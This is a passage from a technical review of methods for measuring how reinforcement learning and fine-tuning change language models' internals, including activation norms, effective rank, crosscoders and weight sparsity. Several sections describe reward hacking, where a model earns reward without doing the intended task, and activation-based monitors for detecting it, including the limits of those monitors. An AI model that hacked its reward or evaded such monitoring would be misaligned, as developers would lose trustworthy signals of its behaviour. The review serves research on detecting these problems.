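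A single extreme score probably doesn't explain the collapse in entropy, at least on MBPP. Tan and colleagues estimated the standard deviations by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the same questions, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the entropy for each. Any given question is missing from about 37 per cent of these samples. If one question had caused the collapse, the entropy should have returned to about 0.25 in the samples without it, and the standard deviation would have been more than 0.1. For GRPO on MBPP it was 0.004. Either several questions had extreme scores, or the code used the same bins for every sample.

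The figures for GRPO on MATH-500 fit the first possibility. The entropy was 0.008 and its standard deviation was 0.030, almost four times as large, so a few of the resampled values must have been far higher than 0.008. If about four questions had extreme scores, a small share of the samples would miss all four, which would produce a standard deviation of roughly this size.

The extreme scores could come from questions on which the model is unusually uncertain. The gradient would be large on those questions, and all the edges would score high. That would raise intensity and stretch the histogram but leave kurtosis unchanged.

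On MBPP, if 8 questions out of 100 had scores about 13 times the usual size after GRPO and the other 92 scores did not change, the average would roughly double, as it did in the GRPO model. The rise in intensity that Tan and colleagues replicated in 12 of 12 comparisons could therefore also come partly from a few questions, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the model handles most problems.

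One could check this without further training by computing intensity for each question and comparing the medians before and after. If the median also doubled, the connections scored higher on most questions. If it hardly moved, a few questions caused the increase. Recomputing the entropy after dividing each question's scores by their sum would show whether the collapse has the same cause.

The fall in kurtosis is less vulnerable to this problem because the metric weights every question equally, regardless of scale. It is also the most consistent result in the two studies, as kurtosis fell in 50 of 53 comparisons when DPO is included. However, of the three metrics, kurtosis distinguishes least between training methods.

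### Higher intensity did not mean higher accuracy

Tan and colleagues' versions differ in only a few settings, so it is easier to see whether intensity and accuracy rise together. In the versions trained without the KL penalty, the larger rise in intensity did not come with the larger gain in accuracy. On MBPP, GRPO almost doubled intensity, from 0.00157 to 0.00310, and improved accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while CD-RFT raised intensity by only 5 per cent, to 0.00165, and improved accuracy by 8.3 points. CD-RFT was also slightly more accurate overall, at 41.7 per cent against 40.4 for GRPO.

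CD-RFT's lead of 1.3 points could be luck, since there was only one training run of each kind. But the argument requires only that CD-RFT achieved a similar improvement with almost none of the increase in intensity, and the evidence for that on MBPP is fairly good.

The Logic-graph results suggest the same thing, though the metrics there were computed on only 19 to 23 questions. GRPO with the KL penalty had the largest rise in intensity, from 0.00159 to 0.00379, and its accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher than the untrained model's. CD-RFT without the penalty had the smallest rise in intensity, to 0.00191, and the largest gain in accuracy, 6.8 points.

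Tan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between how active a component is and how much it controls the answer. A simpler possibility is that intensity mostly reflected the models' confidence, or a few unusual questions. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because they omit each model's average confidence and the intensity on each question.

### Other replications and larger models

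Tan and colleagues' study appears to be the only published replication so far. Two papers from October 2026 cite the original finding without repeating the measurements. *Many Biases, One Circuit* lists it among earlier studies of what happens inside a model after pretraining. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* describes the evidence on reinforcement learning as less settled than the evidence on fine-tuning in general, where most studies find that models reuse circuits they already had. It adds that existing accounts of how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour and weights do not specify how large an internal change to expect.

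Nobody appears to have published these three metrics for a model much larger than 7 billion parameters. Memory is one obstacle, since the method stores every block's output and gradient for the scored text. Longer answers need more memory, which is why Zhang and colleagues' results for Distilled-Qwen stop at α = 0.1. The missing settings are among those that would matter most, because models that reason at length before answering are now common.

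## Measuring the activations themselves: size, direction and geometry

Measures that use only activations help show whether a change in edge scores came from the activations or the gradients. They need no loss or backward pass, so they take less memory and suit longer answers and larger models. But they don't show whether the model's output depends on what they measure. As with edge scores, it is best to run both models on the same text.

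### How large the signals are

The simplest measure is the length, or norm, of the residual stream after each layer, averaged over tokens:

$$\|h_\ell\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_c h_{\ell,c}^2}$$

where c runs over the coordinates. The same formula gives the length of each block's output. Output lengths help to explain a change in edge scores, because at a single token position the size of a score is a product of three factors:

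$$|I_{\text{EAP}}(O,H)| = \|\nabla_H \mathcal{L}\| \; \|O\| \; |\cos\theta|$$

Here θ is the angle between the output and the gradient. If the scores rise by 10 per cent while the norms of the outputs stay the same, either the gradients grew or the outputs now align better with them.

A few very large activations can dominate a norm. Many transformers have a handful of coordinates with values hundreds of times larger than the rest, often at the first token. Suppose a vector has 3,999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000. Its norm is about 1,002. If training doubles all the ordinary coordinates, the norm rises by only 0.6 per cent. If training instead reduces only the large coordinate, by a tenth, the norm falls by 10 per cent. The median absolute coordinate would double in the first case and stay the same in the second, so reporting it alongside the norm is useful. Leaving out the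 first token also helps.

Normalisation makes norms harder to interpret. Suppose the stream has length 100 when it reaches a block, and the block adds a vector of length 10. If training doubles the stream's length, normalisation cancels the doubling, so the block still adds a vector of length 10. That is now 5 per cent of the stream's length instead of 10 per cent, so it changes the stream's direction less. The ratio of the block's output length to the stream's length is therefore usually more informative than either length alone.

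Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used a norm to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. They measured how much the final layer shrinks the stream:

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\text{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means the norm sums the coordinates' absolute values. They call this difference energy loss and average it over the tokens of an answer. Energy loss rose gradually as they trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO. It was also higher in answers that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking, such as excessively cautious or repetitive ones, than in the same model's normal answers.

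Energy loss can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. If the final layer's input has a norm of 500 and its output has a norm of 400, the energy loss is the difference, 100. Halving the output raises the energy loss to 300, but the final normalisation undoes the halving, so the model predicts the same tokens. Anyone repeating the measurement should check whether their code reads the output before or after that normalisation, because some common software returns the last hidden state after it.

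The link with hacked answers suggests that scale wasn't the only factor in these models. Miao and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the difference in energy loss from the SFT model. On a set of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalised Llama3-8B to one trained with ordinary PPO 76 per cent of the time, and preferred the ordinary one 7 per cent of the time. Against PPO with a KL penalty, it preferred the model with the energy-loss penalty on 59 per cent of prompts and the other on 11 per cent. The energy-loss penalty seems useful, but it may work by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point overall, so the result doesn't establish that energy loss causes reward hacking.

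### Which way the activations moved

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's shows the direction of a change as well as its size. For text k, layer ℓ and token position j, the difference and its average over n texts are

$$\delta^{(k)}_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{trained},(k)}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{reference},(k)}_{\ell,j}, \qquad \bar\delta_{\ell,j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta^{(k)}_{\ell,j}$$

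The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights, so the coordinates usually keep roughly the same meaning. It would not make sense for two models trained separately from scratch.

This average can be surprisingly informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) computed it for 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact about baking, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. The paper used activations from the middle layer, on only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

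They then translated each average difference into the tokens it most resembled, and also added it to the trained model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. For the baking model, the tokens included words such as "culinary", and adding the difference made the model write about cakes. An AI agent that received these results and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

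Minder and colleagues also tested whether the trained models used this direction. When they replaced each activation's component along it with the reference model's value, loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the trace, often at a ratio of only one part to ten.

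The study covers only supervised fine-tuning on fixed datasets, so its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to a single idea shared by every training example, and they found little or no trace after broad chat training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics has a narrow subject, but the model writes its own varied answers, so it is hard to predict how strong a trace it would leave. Applying the method to the released pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied would be an easy way to find out.

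An average difference of zero does not mean that nothing changed. If training moves the activations by a vector v on half the texts and by −v on the other half, the average is zero although every activation has moved. The following ratio detects this:

$$S = \frac{\|\bar\delta\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \|\delta^{(k)}\|^2}$$

It is 1 when every text shifts in the same way and 0 when the shifts cancel.

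Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a related measure to compare reinforcement learning with SFT in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* At each layer, they projected the activations onto the two directions with the most variance and took the mean position. They then averaged these positions over all layers and measured how far the average moved during training. Starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, they trained one model with GRPO and two with SFT on the same mathematical questions. A larger model wrote the SFT answers, with its reasoning mode on for one SFT model and off for the other. The last column of the table gives the average score on four benchmarks that need little reasoning, on which the base model scored 45.7.

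| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT, reasoning mode on | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, reasoning mode off | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the model's internal structure better than SFT does, and that this helps explain why its other abilities survive. The shifts on mathematics and other reasoning tasks fit this conclusion. But on non-reasoning tasks, the scores of the GRPO model and the first SFT model differ by 32 points even though the two models shifted by almost the same amount. The second SFT model shifted three times as much as the first and scored higher. So the size of the shift does not predict how much ability a model loses.

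One reason may be that the measure uses only two directions, and a few large activations can determine both. It also averages over layers, so layers with longer vectors count for more. Anyone who repeats the analysis should project both models onto the same axes, because the sign of a high-variance direction is arbitrary and could flip between separate calculations.

### How similar two sets of activations are

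Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Large activations distort this measure too. If two vectors share one coordinate of 1,000 and have 3,999 unrelated coordinates of 1 or −1, their cosine is about 0.996. Without the shared coordinate, it would be close to zero. Subtracting the average activation from both vectors before comparing them removes the effect of a coordinate that is large on every text.

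Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Both models read the same n texts, and each model's activations form a matrix with one row per text. After subtracting the mean of every column, one computes

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \; \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the models place the texts in the same arrangement, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other. It can therefore compare models whose coordinates do not match, which cosine similarity can't do.

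Directions with high variance dominate CKA. Suppose the reference model's activations vary in two uncorrelated directions, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second. If training replaces the signal in the second direction with an unrelated one of the same variance, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If training replaces only the first signal, CKA is about 0.0001. But the model's answers may depend entirely on the second signal, in which case replacing it would ruin them while barely lowering CKA, and replacing the first signal would leave them unchanged.

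The directions with the most variance can matter very little to a model's accuracy. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten highest-variance directions from several pretrained models. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 97.0 to 96.6 per cent, and it was still 97.0 per cent when they removed the top 50. When they kept only the top ten, accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent. A high CKA score can come mostly from these directions, so it is weak evidence that two models work in the same way.

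### How many directions the activations use

Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations spread over. One takes an activation vector from each of many texts and calculates their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

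If two directions have shares of 0.5 each, the entropy in the brackets is 0.693 and the effective rank is exactly 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38, because the activations still vary in two directions but mostly along one.

A related measure is how quickly the variances decline from the strongest direction to the weakest. Li and colleagues fit them to a power law:

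$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\gamma}$$

The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if γ is 1, and a hundredth if γ is 2. When the variance declines faster, the effective rank is usually lower.

Studies define effective rank differently. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances if the activations are centred. Variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1 then become 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75 instead of 1.38. The two studies' values are therefore not comparable, although the direction of change may be.

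A single strong direction can also lower the effective rank sharply. If 100 directions have equal variance, the effective rank is 100. If one of them grows until it holds half of the total variance, the effective rank falls to about 20, even though the other 99 have not changed. Apparent compression may therefore come from one direction that has little effect on the model's output. Recalculating the rank without the few strongest directions would show whether this is the case.

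### What effective rank showed for reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues followed the Tülu-3.1-8B model, which is based on Llama 3.1, through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during reinforcement learning, a fall they describe as compression.

Li and colleagues connect it with a loss of variety in the model's answers. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more problems than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. This would be expected if training had made the model more reliable on familiar kinds of solution and less likely to produce unusual ones. But the evidence comes from one series of models, and they call their findings primarily correlational.

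Compression also happens during ordinary pretraining, and it isn't necessarily harmful. In the same study, effective rank fell, rose and fell again during pretraining, and answers to factual questions improved most during the second fall.

Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not consistently compress the models' activations. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on about 8,000 difficult MATH problems and calculated the effective rank of the activations within each answer. It rose in Qwen and fell in Llama, although both models improved. They also averaged the activations over each answer, and the effective rank of these averages across the validation questions tended to rise with accuracy.

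The two studies may not conflict, because they measure different things. Li and colleagues take one vector from the end of each input text, while Huang and colleagues use the answers that the model writes during training. In Huang and colleagues' study, effective rank can rise just because the text has changed. Longer answers can also raise it, because an answer's effective rank cannot exceed its number of tokens.

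Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers often had a higher effective rank than correct ones, so a higher rank within an answer was not a sign of better reasoning. A measure they call effective rank acceleration was a better sign that an answer was correct. It tracks changes in the gap between the rank of the answer so far and the average rank at earlier points.

The name "acceleration" is slightly misleading, because the value can be positive when the rank is growing steadily. For example, if the rank is 10 after 100 tokens, 14 after 200 and 18 after 300, it is growing at a constant rate. But the gap between the current rank and the average of the earlier ones is 14 − 10 = 4 at the second point and 18 − 12 = 6 at the third, so the measure gives an acceleration of 2.

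### Compressed activations and more varied edge scores

Li and colleagues report a fall in effective rank, while Zhang and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning makes internal pathways more diverse. These findings can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because they rely on different entropies. Effective rank is based on how variance is divided among directions, while Zhang and colleagues measure how varied the sizes of the edge scores are.

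In the earlier worked example, one edge dominated the reference model, all ten contributed in model B, and the histogram entropy rose from 0.325 to 0.693. Even as more blocks contribute to the answer, the variance of the activations can become more concentrated in one direction. For example, all ten edges might lead to the output layer, and the reference model's final activations might vary equally in two directions, for an entropy of 0.693. If all ten blocks in B write along the same direction, and that direction now holds 90 per cent of the variance, the entropy of the variance shares falls to 0.325.

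This shows only that the two findings are compatible. The findings come from different models, and Tan and colleagues found that the entropy of edge scores usually fell after GRPO. The measures also rank the training methods differently. DPO clearly raised effective rank in Tülu but had no consistent effect on the size or entropy of edge scores in Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5 pair. Computing both measures on the same checkpoints would show whether they move in opposite directions in practice.

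### Could activations warn of reward hacking?

Developers want to detect reward hacking before it becomes common in a model's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that monitoring outputs is not enough, because a model can learn a shortcut, such as flattering the user, with little effect on the KL penalty. The survey describes an internal alternative, the Cluster Separation Index, which is used to find answers whose representations lie far outside the compact region formed during reward model training.

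The survey calls such outliers early indicators. However, the index is computed from answers the model has already written, so it can alert developers before a human reviewer notices a problem, but not before the model starts producing problematic answers. Energy loss has a similar limitation. Miao and colleagues show that it rises during training and is higher in hacked answers, but this association isn't evidence that it gives advance warning. A rise alone can't serve as a warning, because energy loss rose in every model they trained.

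In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) report a signal that appears early in an answer. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models, without reinforcement learning, on fixed examples of reward hacking, ordinary instructions or a mixture of the two. They then trained a classifier to tell from the activations at each token whether a model had trained only on hacking examples or only on ordinary ones.

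They tested it on the models trained on mixtures, treating GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as correct. It had an F1 score between 0.76 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest near the start in Llama but near the end in Qwen. A monitor that checks only the opening would therefore work worse for Qwen.

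The classifier may partly detect the fine-tuning instead of the behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can shift activations even on unrelated text, and such a shift would distinguish the two models whether or not a particular answer was hacked. A stricter test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same model.

Another approach is to track a known trait. One averages the activations on texts that show the trait, subtracts the average on similar texts that don't, and follows the position of each checkpoint along the resulting direction v:

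$$s_t = \frac{\langle \bar h_t,\, v\rangle}{\|v\|}$$

Here h̄ₜ is the average activation at checkpoint t on a fixed set of prompts. Minder and colleagues cite research on persona vectors, which represent character traits this way, and on using them to control traits during fine-tuning. A change in s does not by itself show that the trait has changed. Training may move the activations in many directions, so one should compare the change in s with changes along directions for unrelated traits. The two sets of texts should also match in length and style, or v may mostly represent differences in those.

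None of these results shows that an activation measure gave warning during reinforcement learning before the behaviour appeared. To test whether one can, a researcher would fix the measure and its alarm threshold using some training runs, then apply them to new ones. At every checkpoint, a judge would also check a sample of answers for reward hacking. The warning time is the number of steps between the alarm and the first detected hacking. The new runs should include some without reward hacking, so that false alarms count against the measure.

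The judge has to read enough answers for a fair comparison with the activation measure. If 1 per cent of answers are hacked and the judge reads 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none. The activation measure could then appear to give advance warning of behaviour that had already begun.

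## Tracking individual features and weights

Norms, similarity scores and effective rank each summarise a whole layer, so they can't show which properties of the text a model represents differently after training. To find out, researchers describe the model before and after training with the same dictionary of features, or compare individual weights, which keep their positions in the matrix throughout training.

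### One dictionary for two models

For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f_j(x) = \max(0, \langle e_j, x\rangle + b_j), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here eⱼ and bⱼ determine when feature j is active, fⱼ is its strength on this token, the decoder vector dⱼ is its direction in activation space, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\, \|d_j\|$$

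The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

Two autoencoders trained separately can't be compared directly, because each numbers its features arbitrarily. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on several sets of activations at once. For two models, a crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token and computes one strength for each feature. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder vector. The penalty becomes

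$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{tr}}\|\right)$$

where "ref" stands for the reference model and "tr" for the trained one. If only the trained model has a feature, the reference model's decoder vector for it should shrink to zero. The relative norm measures this:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tr}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{tr}}\|}$$

Some studies use a second version, which also runs from 0 to 1:

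$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tr}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{tr}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|)}\right)$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a feature as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, specific to the trained model if Δ is above 0.9, and specific to the reference model if Δ is below 0.1. The table applies these limits to four features.

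| Length in reference model | Length in trained model | R | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.875 | None |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | Trained model only |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Reference model only |

Both versions compare only the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors in the two models. The vectors can have the same length but point in different directions, so the cosine between them is also worth reporting.

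### How the penalty makes shared features look new

Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the trained model and 0.3 in the reference model. R should be 0.77, well short of specific. On a token where the feature is active with f = 1, a decoder vector of length r in the reference model adds

$$(0.3 - r)^2 + \lambda r$$

to the loss. With λ = 0.6, this is smallest at r = 0. The same calculation for the trained model gives a length of 0.7, so R is 1 and the feature appears to be entirely new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

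They also describe a second fault, latent decoupling, in which the reference model has the feature but the crosscoder reconstructs it there with other features. For example, one shared feature with length 1 in both models and strength 1 adds 2λ to the penalty. Two such features, each used by only one model, also add λ + λ = 2λ. Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder can split a single property into one "new" feature and one "lost" one.

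To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues measure how much of the supposedly new feature is present in the reference model's activations h. Their method fits a scale factor for each model by least squares and divides one by the other, which reduces to

$$\nu_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, \langle d_j^{\text{tr}}, h^{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rangle}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, \langle d_j^{\text{tr}}, h^{\text{tr}}(x_i)\rangle}$$

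The ratio is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the example above it would be about 0.3, although R is 1.

They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The penalised crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but many had ratios like those of shared features. A crosscoder that kept only the strongest features across each batch of text largely avoided the problem. It has no penalty on length, and splitting one property into two features uses two of the limited places. The crosscoder without the penalty is the better choice for a new comparison. Researchers who already have a penalised crosscoder can still compute ν without retraining it.

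### Reinforcement learning and SFT from the same base

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare GRPO with SFT on 47,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and from Qwen2.5-7B. For SFT, they used only the correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. SFT reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent, whereas GRPO reduced it to 76.1 per cent.

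In crosscoders trained on the middle layer, most features had a relative norm near 0.5 after both SFT and GRPO. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, which the model had gained, and some near 0, which it had lost. GRPO produced very few at either extreme. The same contrast appeared in a crosscoder trained on all three models at once, and when the experiment was repeated with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

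These crosscoders use the penalised loss, so some of the features specific to SFT may be artefacts. The penalty turns partial differences into complete ones, so it probably exaggerated the contrast rather than creating it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more serious concern. It was 50 times higher for SFT, so some of the difference may come from the larger steps rather than the method. The choice of text could also matter, because half of it was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, in which features that GRPO strengthened in the model's own answers may be rare.

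Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders at five checkpoints of each run and compared the 50 most model-specific features. Under SFT the same features stayed near the top, but under GRPO the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until late in training. They interpret this as continuing reorganisation. But if GRPO made hardly any features model-specific, the top 50 would have nearly equal scores, and small errors would be enough to reorder them.

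Finally, they looked for features behind the improvement on tasks outside mathematics. They took questions that only the GRPO model answered correctly and selected the features that were more active in that model on all five tasks. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Setting these features to zero made the GRPO models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the questions. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 12.5 to 55.6 per cent of the questions correctly.

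Shi and colleagues chose questions that the GRPO models answer correctly and the base models get wrong. The scores therefore start at 100 per cent and zero, and any disturbance can only lower the first and raise the second, as expected. If an intervention scrambled the answers to four-option questions, a base model would get about a quarter right. PIQA, one of two further benchmarks, has only two options, so scrambling would give about half, which could account for the reported gains of 28 and 33 per cent. The largest gains on the other tasks are too big to explain this way. Still, Shi and colleagues report no interventions on randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to the features they selected.

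### Following features through training

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* avoids matching separate dictionaries by training a crosscoder across many snapshots of pretraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses a simpler method for reinforcement learning, called Fixed-SAE Track. It pools activations from the starting model and all later checkpoints, trains one sparse autoencoder per layer on the pool, and then freezes it. Feature 4,974 is then the same direction at every step, and its drift is the change in its average strength:

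$$\text{drift}_j = \bar f_j(\text{last checkpoint}) - \bar f_j(\text{start})$$

The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. Only about ten features changed substantially, and 86 per cent of the total increase took place in the first 50 steps. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. (Another table in the paper gives drifts of up to 0.81, so the absolute sizes are hard to interpret.)

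Most of the strengthened features mark formatting, as described earlier. To test their effect, the researchers added these features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27. The table compares the result with GRPO. Strict accuracy counts only correct answers in the format that earned reward, while lenient accuracy counts correct answers in any format.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
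|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After GRPO | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, mostly because the model put its answers where the grader checked for them. The differences in lenient accuracy were within the margin of error. Doubling the strength of the intervention reduced strict accuracy to zero.

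A different set of features mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, whereas removing a set of formatting features changed it by only 0.008, and removing random sets had almost no effect. Holding the arithmetic features at a fixed strength in the starting model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34. These features stayed active while the trained model worked through a problem but faded in the starting model. So the features already existed before training, and training seems to have changed when the model used them.

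The method is less suited to finding new features. The autoencoder does not reconstruct about 52 per cent of the variance in the activations, and a new feature could be in the unreconstructed part. A feature that appears only in the last checkpoints is also rare in the pooled data, so the dictionary may not include it. The abstract mentions a synthetic benchmark with known new features, but the paper reports no results from it.

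### Tool use and a single feature

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model by forcing the other model's decoder vectors for those features to zero. A relative norm of 1 for these features is therefore a result of the design rather than a finding.

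Among the features reserved for the trained model, the one that best separated tool-use text from ordinary text responds to the markers around tool calls and replies. Multiplying its contribution by 32 at layer 13 raised the share of answers that named an available tool by 65 percentage points. The increase was at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested.

The intervention took place in the trained model, so it shows that strengthening this feature makes that model call tools more often, but not that the feature would give the base model the same ability. Shportko and colleagues also didn't test whether removing the feature stops the trained model from calling tools, which most readers would expect from the word "localizing". The figure is the best result from many settings tried on the same 40 prompts, and they haven't repeated it on new ones.

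The measure also rewards tool calls that nobody asked for. In the paper's example, the user's request was unclear, and the model at first reasonably asked for more details. With the feature strengthened, it instead invented a request to split a list and called the right tool for it, which counted as correct.

Another result suggests that the score is easy to raise. Before any intervention, the trained model named an available tool on 19 per cent of prompts. Replacing its activations with the crosscoder's imperfect reconstructions raised this to 50 per cent on average, and all 48 crosscoders increased it. A random disturbance of the same size would have been a useful control. An ordinary crosscoder also reached a gain of 70 points but used 33 features, so how concentrated tool use appears depends partly on the dictionary.

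### Three ways to measure a change in weights

If W is a weight matrix before training and ΔW is the change, the simplest measure is the share of entries in ΔW that are not zero, or that exceed a small tolerance. Another is the relative size of the update:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F}$$

The relative size of a change and the share of weights that moved can give very different impressions. In a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, each of size 0.02, moving every weight by 0.00003 gives a relative change of 0.15 per cent, measured by the Frobenius norm. Moving only one weight in a hundred, by 0.0003, gives the same figure.

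Neither measure shows how much the matrix's output changes. If the signs in W are random and the update is spread evenly over all input directions, the output changes by about 0.15 per cent. If the whole update acts on one direction and the input points that way, the output changes by nearly 5 per cent.

The third measure concerns direction. A singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ:

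$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

One can then measure the angle between a direction before and after training, but a small change to the matrix can greatly rotate directions with similar strengths. Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of a two-by-two diagonal matrix rotates its directions by 3° if their strengths are 3 and 1, but by 44° if they are 1.01 and 1. Comparing the space spanned by the strongest ten or so directions is safer than comparing them one by one, provided the last of them is clearly stronger than the next direction.

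### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Rajani and colleagues compared how GRPO and SFT changed a model's weights when training on the same mathematics problems. Both methods changed the query and key matrices most, which determine which tokens attention heads attend to. SFT made larger updates overall and also changed the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers more than GRPO did. They suspected that this was why SFT harmed performance on knowledge tests, so they tried freezing parts of the model. The results were inconclusive, as freezing helped on one benchmark and hurt on others.

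*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counted unchanged weights in released models, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Unchanged weights (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 68.5 |
| Mistral, PPO | 80.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO after SFT | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, GRPO without SFT | 86.0 |
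| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT on its own correct answers | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary SFT | 6.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, DPO on unfamiliar text | 7.7 |

The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over almost all matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the training text is close to what the model would write itself. A KL penalty made almost no difference to sparsity (69.8 per cent of weights were unchanged with it, 68.8 per cent without).

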